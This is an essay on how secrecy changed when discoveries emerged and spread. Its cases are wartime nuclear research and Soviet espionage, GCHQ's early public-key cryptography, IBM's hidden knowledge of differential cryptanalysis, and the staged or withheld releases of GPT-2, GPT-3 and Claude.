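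In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but later agreed to when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon absorbs about two and a half times as many neutrons as Fermi had found. Bothe wrote that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. Germany relied on heavy water and never had enough of it, while Fermi used graphite in the first working reactor, which he built in Chicago in December 1942.

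Weart thought that if the Columbia physicists had published their number, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". On this account, Bothe made a mistake that American secrecy kept anyone in Germany from noticing. After the war, Heisenberg also blamed Bothe.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject almost all of this. They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. His figure for the graphite he tested was about 20% too high because he used an inaccurate value for another property of carbon. Fermi used the same value, and his figure came out close to the truth almost certainly by mistake. The German graphite was in fact unsuitable, because it contained two to five times as much boron, a strong neutron absorber, as the American graphites Fermi's team considered.

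German physicists also worked out much of this for themselves. A few months after Bothe's test, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found boron in the same brand of graphite, and by March 1942 he had written that the boron explained part of Bothe's result. In its February 1942 review, the army also mentioned the impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer graphite. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany's imports from America had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

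The Americans nearly gave up on graphite as well. Early in 1941, a manufacturer told Szilard that it didn't want to do the research needed to remove the boron. The following winter, physicists visited a small Pennsylvania company that had found an unusually pure coke from a local refinery. The physicists then obtained the highest priority rating in the war economy, and within a week the government had taken over the production capacity of National Carbon, the largest firm in the business.

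Popp and colleagues agree that Germany was right to choose heavy water. They call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", which is an overstatement given its 20% error. They also say that the army based its choice on Bothe's work, but they date the choice to May 1940, and he did not complete the work until January 1941. If the May date is right, his experiment can't have caused the choice.

Fermi's number would still have been useful to the Germans. Heisenberg had predicted almost exactly the same value in 1939, and Bothe took his own result as evidence that Heisenberg was wrong. If Fermi's measurement had been published, Bothe would probably have blamed his graphite instead of carbon itself. That might have led to the diagnosis a few months earlier, but the Germans would still have needed pure coke. After the war, however, a Siemens manager claimed that his firm could have provided purer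 graphite in 1940, but only in a small quantity.

Germany's own secrecy may have done as much damage as America's. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly what Hanle had found.

### What physicists inferred from the journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. According to Scientific Russia, he was a lieutenant in the Red Army early in 1942 when he saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague on the later Soviet project, as recalling that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's discovery was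 one of the things that convinced the Soviets that there was an American project.

Anyone could have noticed that American physicists were publishing less. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and said the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed anything. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* found it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, because spies had by then delivered much better evidence. The absence of published papers could show that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but not that they would succeed.

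Allied physicists made the reverse inference about Germany, whose journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, went through several years of them and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, read a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but warned that the ignorance might be faked. Peierls was right as well, but his finding didn't slow the Americans. Popp and colleagues think that no prudent intelligence officer would have relied on such evidence, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had too much momentum to stop.

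### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

The most valuable secret of the war's early years came from Peierls and Otto Frisch, another refugee in Birmingham. In March 1940, they argued in a short memorandum that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, where others had assumed tons of the ordinary kind. They apparently wrote it in a few days. The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to check the argument, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Britain shared the report with the Americans. By October it had also reached Moscow, almost certainly through John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" spies.

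The Soviet leadership did nothing with the report for almost a year. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the German army was approaching Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the British had planted the report. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, read the stolen documents that autumn and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Even so, the project had perhaps a thousand people early in 1945, about as many as the German project. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400.

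A month later, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. But Stalin did not order a crash programme until August, after the destruction of Hiroshima. By 1951, the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

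Holloway believes that espionage saved the Soviets "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which also quotes Kurchatov as saying that the stolen material gave "very important guidelines for our research". A popular account, MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, puts historians' estimate at one to two years. Nobody can say precisely how much time espionage saved, because Soviet scientists were also learning from their own experiments and from the Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published within days of Hiroshima.

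The gain wasn't larger partly because Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, and his colleagues had to check everything themselves in case Fuchs's description was unreliable. Another reason is that the Soviets needed uranium, which stolen documents couldn't supply. Khariton went to Germany with a Soviet mission in May 1945 and helped to find about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building their first reactor. If he was right, this one find saved the reactor builders roughly as much time as all the spying may have saved the whole project. But in August 1945 the Soviet Union still didn't know where it would get enough uranium for a crash programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to secure the world's supply and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of it. The Soviets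 found large deposits in their zone of Germany in 1946.

The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because the Soviets had almost no useful intelligence about it. Fuchs had reported on one early American meeting, but the ideas he passed on were misleading. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets tested one with similar features three years later. That gap is shorter than the 49 months between the two countries' first atomic bombs, even though spies had helped the Soviets much more with the atomic bomb. By the 1950s, however, the Soviets already had the laboratories, factories and experienced staff, so the comparison doesn't show that espionage was worthless.

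Americans disagreed widely about how long secrecy would protect their lead. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists insisted there was "no secret to be kept". Only weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet government didn't announce its success, but an American aircraft picked up the fallout, and President Truman told the public in September 1949, less than a month after the test.

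### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could design a bomb without access to secrets. They gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has released about the experiment.

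They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have shown them they were on the right track. Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took three years and about three person-years of effort. In April 1967 the laboratory assessed the finished design in a "hypothetical test". Nobody built it, but Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

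Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the bomb's designers had succeeded. Censors had removed the report's main conclusions, but in what remained, Livermore's reviewers called the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. The papers released in 2025 weaken his case somewhat. A 1967 State Department notice called the design "workable", and Frank began official briefings by calling the experiment a success. However, both judgements originated at the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the technical evidence is still secret.

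Even if the design would have worked, Dobson and his colleagues weren't isolated in the way that matters most for being first. They had twenty years of published physics and knew that a bomb had already been built, and they counted both as advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The experiment suggests that a few capable people can catch up on a design with modest resources after others have shown that it works, but it provides no evidence that they could have produced the first one.

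Building a bomb also takes much more than a design. The experiment's cost estimate was about $60 million for plants to make the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. Manhattan Project spending was weighted even more heavily toward producing this material. By the end of 1945, the project had spent about $74 million on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, and about $1.6 billion, more than twenty times as much, on the two sites that produced uranium-235 and plutonium.

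### What money did to the date

Most of the ideas behind the bomb would have come at about the same time without any particular physicist. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum was further ahead of its time, preceding the next known calculation by about a year. In May 1941, an official American committee was still describing a kind of bomb that would not have worked. But that same year, before the German invasion ended their work, two Soviet physicists, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, independently calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium.

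If any secret held Germany back, it was more likely the memorandum than the graphite measurement. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that Germany had nothing like the memorandum. Secrecy only partly explains this, because Peierls had already published the paper that both calculations relied on. The Soviets had read and used that paper, but no German physicist is known to have done so, although many were capable of it.

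Money made a much larger difference. Popp and colleagues think that American and German reactor experiments ran roughly in parallel until the middle of 1942. That summer the United States formally established the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research in the whole war, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. By the end of 1943, one American pilot reactor held seven times as much uranium metal as Germany produced during the war. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only with an aggressive programme begun by about mid-1940. Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for such a programme.

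The Manhattan Project took three years from its formal start to its first test, and the Soviet crash programme took four, in a country the war had devastated. In the three years before Hiroshima, the Soviet project had competent physicists and excellent intelligence but little else, and did not get beyond laboratory work.

Any estimate of how much later the first bomb would have come without the Manhattan Project is guesswork, but the delay would probably have been longer than the four years the Soviet Union took to follow. Soviet scientists had American secrets, which may have saved them one or two years, and Stalin had the example of Hiroshima. Without either, a Soviet crash programme that began in August 1945 might have produced a bomb in 1950 or 1951, and it is hard to see why Stalin would have started one so soon. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1941 but did not test one until October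 1952, even though its scientists had spent years working with the Americans. The Manhattan Project therefore probably brought the bomb forward by at least five years. Its secrecy mainly affected how soon the second country followed, and by a year or two at most.

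## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret and then again in public

Building an atomic bomb took uranium and factories, but some discoveries need little more than pencil and paper. In cryptography, the science of secret writing, government agencies knew of two such discoveries and kept them secret until outsiders made them again.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a private message, and the two have never met. Until the 1970s, they would have needed a safe way to share a secret key, the setting that determines how a cipher scrambles a message. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, uses padlocks to explain the solution. Bob makes hundreds of padlocks that all open with one key, keeps the key and leaves the open padlocks at post offices. Alice puts her message in a box, locks it with one of Bob's padlocks and posts it. Only Bob can open the box, and he never had to send anyone his key.

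In public-key cryptography, Bob publishes a number that acts as a padlock. Anyone can use it to encrypt a message to him, but reading the message takes a second number, which he keeps private. The scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo without the second number.

### What GCHQ found

James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that protected the government's own communications. In the 1960s, the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. Then he read a 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories suggesting that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and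 the caller would not need a secret. Ellis realised that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

In January 1970, Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* proved that digital messages could work the same way, at least in principle. Ellis imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone may inspect. Bob picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends Alice the result. Alice uses that result and her message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. Bob then uses the third table to recover the message from Alice's entry and his original number. An eavesdropper would have to search the tables entry by entry, which is infeasible if they are large enough. Building tables that large would also be infeasible, and Ellis admitted that attempts to find a practical version had failed.

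Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a scheme that relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Bob picks primes P and Q, such that neither divides the other minus one, and sends out their product, N. Alice writes her message as a number smaller than N, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder.

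Suppose Bob picks the small primes 5 and 7, so their product, N, is 35. Alice's message is 2. She raises it to the power 35, divides the result by 35, and sends the remainder, 18. Bob uses his primes to work out two decoding powers, 5 and 3. 18 to the power 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18 to the power 3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 2, which is Alice's message. An eavesdropper could also factor 35, but not a number with hundreds of digits.

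Malcolm Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (January 1974) described another scheme, in which the message crosses the line three times. Alice locks it, Bob adds his own lock, Alice removes hers, and Bob removes his. Williamson later devised a simpler scheme that lets two people create a shared key in the open. Both know a small number x and a large number q. Alice picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of x^a on division by q, while Bob picks b and sends the remainder of x^b. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both end up with the remainder of x^(ab). An eavesdropper sees both transmissions but has no easy way to find a or b.

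### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a computer conference in June 1976. Ralph Merkle had been working on the same problem separately, as a student at Berkeley. In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman published a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's simpler one. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the cipher now called RSA in an April 1977 memo and a February 1978 journal article.

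Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA. In RSA, Bob publishes N and another number, e, and Alice raises her message to the power e. In Cocks's scheme, e equals N. With the primes 5 and 7, an RSA user could instead choose 5 for e. Alice would then send 32, and Bob would recover her message, 2, by raising 32 to the power 5. A small e means less calculation for Alice. Cocks's method of decoding with P and Q separately saves Bob work, and users of RSA later adopted it too.

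| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A cipher based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Between early 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to under 3 years |

The last lag is uncertain. Williamson didn't write up his method until August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman's conference paper, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

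GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a working cipher, while the public researchers took ten months to get from the conference paper to RSA. This is a single comparison and luck played a part, but secrecy probably slowed GCHQ down. Ellis knew his number theory was weak and left the practical methods to others, but he could ask only colleagues with the right clearance. Any mathematician who read Diffie and Hellman's paper could work on their question.

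Academics also found things that GCHQ had missed. Merkle and Hellman's cipher based on the "knapsack problem" had no secret predecessor, though it turned out to be weak. More importantly, GCHQ missed the digital signature, which lets Bob mark a document with his private number so that anyone can check that it came from him. Cocks's arithmetic would have allowed this, but his note doesn't mention it. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, blames GCHQ's military outlook, arguing that people who were securing an army didn't think about the problems of business and personal communication. Ellis's 1970 report begins with the burden of delivering keys safely, so Schneier can't be right that the British did not see their invention as a solution to managing keys.

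### What GCHQ did with its lead

GCHQ seems to have done very little with public-key cryptography. In December 1977, four years after Cocks's note and eight months after the RSA memo, Ellis wrote internally that the agency was considering possible applications. Many of his colleagues worried that an impostor could give Alice his own public key and claim it was Bob's. Ellis's history deliberately omits specific uses, so GCHQ may have used the method later without disclosing it.

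GCHQ published Ellis's history in December 1997, less than a month after he died. On 16 December, the American cryptographer Matt Blaze recommended it to a mailing list in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997). The evidence for GCHQ's priority came from GCHQ itself, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the claims, according to a repost of Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie, whose own claim to priority was at stake, accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

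GCHQ was in the same position as the invented company Alder when Alder keeps its system secret. Nothing is known to have leaked to the academics, so they would presumably have published on the same dates even if Ellis had never read the Bell report. GCHQ therefore made the emergence date of a factoring cipher more than three years earlier without changing when the public could use one.

Whether GCHQ's silence delayed the public discovery depends on what it would otherwise have published, and when. If it had published Cocks's note at once, everyone could have had the cipher in 1973. The benefit would probably have been smaller than a three-year head start suggests, because businesses were only starting to need encryption. Publishing Ellis's proof in 1970 might have saved more time, but few people outside governments were studying cryptography then, so they could have taken much longer than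 ten months to find a practical method.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders took far longer to rediscover a method of breaking ciphers that IBM knew by 1974. IBM was then designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks, using 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. Each round passes the data through eight look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

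In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen positions. Because the machine mixes the same key into both messages, the key cancels out when the attacker compares what enters an S-box in the two cases. The outputs still depend on the key, but some differences between them are much more common than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of them accounts for a quarter of the cases. The attacker follows the most likely differences from round to round, looks for pairs whose final difference fits the prediction, and uses those pairs to deduce parts of the key.

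Coppersmith (1994) writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his colleagues at IBM designed the S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis. They published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised on DES, they feared that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and weaken the American advantage in code-breaking.

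In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began working on the full method that year. In 1989, Shamir showed an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. He and Biham revealed the technique at a conference in August 1990. Gilmore (1990), in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, called it the biggest news of the meeting. The lag was 14 years to the first published ideas and 16 to the full method.

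IBM had built DES to withstand the attack these researchers were missing, which explains the lag better than a lack of interest in the cipher does. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, describe an extensive literature on breaking DES, though nobody had published a shortcut that cut the work of trying every key by more than half. Even with the method, breaking the full DES takes more than 10^14 chosen messages. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker, and that a personal computer could break an eight-round version in two minutes. They credit FEAL, a cipher that lacked DES's protection, with prompting the first version of their attack. If a cipher like FEAL had appeared in 1978, the lag might have been far shorter.

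The number of people looking also mattered. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* credits DES with spurring work in the field by finally giving cryptanalysts an algorithm to study. In 1974, then, hardly anyone outside the agencies and IBM could have found the attack. By contrast, anyone designing a computer network could run into the problem of sharing keys.

IBM's silence was also a clue, but many people misread it, suspecting that the designers were hiding a trap door, or deliberate weakness, when they were actually hiding a strength. Flyorov had correctly guessed from gaps in physics journals that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he already knew the basic science behind the project he was looking for.

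IBM made better use of its secret than GCHQ did, since it protected every DES user from an attack they had never heard of. But other designers got no warning. NTT's engineers had presented FEAL as better than DES in several respects, and anyone who relied on FEAL was exposed to whoever already knew the attack.

### How common is rediscovery?

Sociologists have long collected "multiples", which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, dating from 1420 to 1901 according to Kelly (2010). In one case, at least six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas's reasoning about it: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor once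 its preconditions are in place.

Robert Merton went further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He pointed to the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished at his death, and to others who made the same discoveries without knowing of his. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes discoveries as virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The condition about attention fits the history of differential cryptanalysis well.

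INSEAD Knowledge describes decades of sometimes fierce dispute over whether the discoveries on such lists are really the same, since two people can reach an idea by different routes and express it differently. Two electric railways, for example, might have little in common beyond the name. Cocks's cipher and RSA are an unusually good match, because setting e equal to N in RSA gives Cocks's cipher.

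The lists of multiples also leave out discoveries that nobody else made independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that famous examples therefore can't tell us how often multiples happen. It concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but much less common for the rest.

The discoverers are also not always independent. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes multiple discovery as a concept in which scientists work within a community and rely on constant communication. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were answering a question that Diffie and Hellman had published, just as Cocks was answering one from Ellis. If five teams are all waiting for the same paper, they don't have the five separate chances that the model of independent teams assumes. If Diffie and Hellman had not published, the teams working from their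 question might all have been delayed.

Even an inevitable discovery may not come soon. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Brian Potter, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes on the maser, suspects that such waits are common. If Townes had not had the idea, the world might have waited much longer, and a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person would not show that delay.

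When different people make the same discovery at nearly the same time, the gap between them limits the counterfactual delay. Kelly mentions three chemical discoveries, including the liquefaction of oxygen, that different people made within about a month of each other. If the second discoverer hadn't learned from the first, the first's absence would have delayed the discovery by only about a month. When only one person makes a discovery, the historical record is much harder to interpret, because others usually stop looking once the discovery is public.

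Secret discoveries avoid this problem because other researchers carry on as if nothing had happened. The three-year gap for the factoring cipher and the sixteen-year gap for differential cryptanalysis therefore measure counterfactual delay better than most public multiples do. But they probably make secrets look easier to rediscover than they are. Ellis wrote that agencies normally allow disclosure only when secrecy has no further benefit, and IBM's team disclosed its discovery because Biham and Shamir had published theirs. A discovery that outsiders haven't made is likely to remain secret, so nobody can count it. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known of, he refused to answer.

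## Language models held back from release, 2019 to 2023

GCHQ and IBM hid their discoveries, so the people who repeated them didn't know that anyone had made them before. Companies that held back language models mostly announced what they had built and withheld only the system itself. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Anyone who wants to run one on their own computers needs its weights, the parameters set during training.

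### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million parameters. The full model had 1.5 billion and could write several believable paragraphs. OpenAI explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

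For the first six months, the plan worked mainly because other people cooperated. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two other developers had openly copied the staged approach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced on Twitter that he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but he later changed his mind.

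Shortly after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Following OpenAI's paper, they collected training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that withholding OpenAI's model protected nobody because so many people could replicate it.

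Replication wasn't easy for everyone. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, calls Google's documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare". But the staged release evidently delayed the diffusion of a model like GPT-2 by about six months, not nine, and didn't change when it emerged. The students' success doesn't show how long a similar model would have taken to appear if OpenAI had said nothing, because they had its paper, its smaller models and code that other people had based on its work.

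When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

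The lack of known misuse is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's full model had not been public, and the next largest had been available for less than three months, so the staged release may have prevented harm or there may have been little harm to prevent. According to MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need precedents for handling more dangerous research. In 2024, however, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to predict (quoted in Willison, 2024).

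A staged release also needs good security. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers. The model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time it didn't release the weights at all. That June, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that OpenAI was offering access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' programs send text to OpenAI's computers and get a reply.

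The first reason OpenAI listed for this choice was to fund its research. It also argued, in a post quoted by VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, that it could cut off people who misused an API but could not take back an open-source model. Both the commercial and safety arguments favoured keeping the weights private, so we can't tell from the decision how much the safety argument influenced it.

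Over the next two years, seven companies or partnerships trained nine models of similar design and scale, according to Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. They were DeepMind, Google, Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu, and Microsoft with Nvidia. None of them made the weights widely available. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company, independent group or state laboratory had built such a model alone.

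Cottier originally counted Meta's OPT-175B as the first successful copy of GPT-3 itself. Meta published it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and let approved researchers download the weights. *OPT* (2022) calls the model "comparable to GPT-3", and Cottier found it about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests. But people who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, and Cottier later agreed that he probably shouldn't have counted it as a successful copy. If so, copying GPT-3 took longer than 23 months.

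Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and that the project's total computing, including experiments, cost $49 million. The estimates for Meta two years later were $1.7 million and $6 million, mostly because chips had improved. The next biggest obstacle was a shortage of experienced staff. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy helped found, set out to replicate GPT-3 and got free chips from a cloud company, but only managed to build a model with 20 billion parameters.

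Withheld details mattered much less. Cottier guesses that the lack of published training code cost EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's training settings, such as how much the model is adjusted after each batch of text. He estimates that knowing all of these settings saves someone copying the model about 8% of the computing cost. These estimates are rough, and he warns that many of his ranges span a factor of ten, but they suggest that secrecy about methods delays poorly funded groups more than rich ones.

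DeepMind and Google already had the money, chips and engineers to build a much larger language model, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced it would be worth building. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to scaling up language models and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

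### Models that nobody announced

Companies often finished these models long before anyone outside heard of them. Most of the completion dates below are Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 |
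| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

If the first date is right, OpenAI already had GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, when it released the last version of GPT-2, and the public was still debating whether GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, was too dangerous. Some of the wait before GPT-3's publication was deliberate. An OpenAI employee interviewed for Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, said that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about advanced AI. "But it's months, it doesn't really count," the employee added. Cottier puts the deliberate delay at four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher.

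DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not announce it until the end of 2021. As a result, Naver, a South Korean internet company that announced its model in May 2021, appeared to be the first to follow OpenAI to this scale.

OpenAI's measured lead also depends on which dates are compared. Gopher's paper came out 19 months after GPT-3's. Cottier's headline figure is seven months, because he counts from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. The two training runs ended 14 months apart, and those end dates are the best available evidence of when the capabilities emerged.

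The 14-month gap between GPT-3 and Gopher probably understates how much OpenAI brought the capability forward, because DeepMind knew about GPT-3 for the last seven of those months. Cottier's best guess is that this knowledge sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18. Without it, Gopher would have been ready around June 2021, 20 months after GPT-3, with a range of 15 to 32 months. The delay without OpenAI might have been shorter, since Gopher was better than GPT-3 and DeepMind could have matched GPT-3 sooner, and OpenAI's researchers would have taken their ideas to other companies. Even so, OpenAI seems to have brought the capability forward by more than a year by building GPT-3.

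OpenAI's API delayed the spread of GPT-3's capabilities by less than the 23 months Meta took to match the model. In August 2021, 15 months after the GPT-3 paper, the Israeli startup AI21 Labs let anyone who signed up use Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model of about GPT-3's size.

### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, held back its first model more quietly. In a February 2026 podcast, Dario Amodei said it had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying the company feared starting "an arms race" that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. He called the decision "very commercially expensive".

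ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV. Anthropic therefore held Claude back for at least three and a half months and at most about fourteen. Amodei was speaking more than three years later, and his company benefits from a reputation for caution, so his account of its motives deserves some scepticism. The decision delayed Claude's diffusion but not its emergence. Anthropic had also published research earlier in 2022 on how to train this kind of assistant, so it had not kept the method secret.

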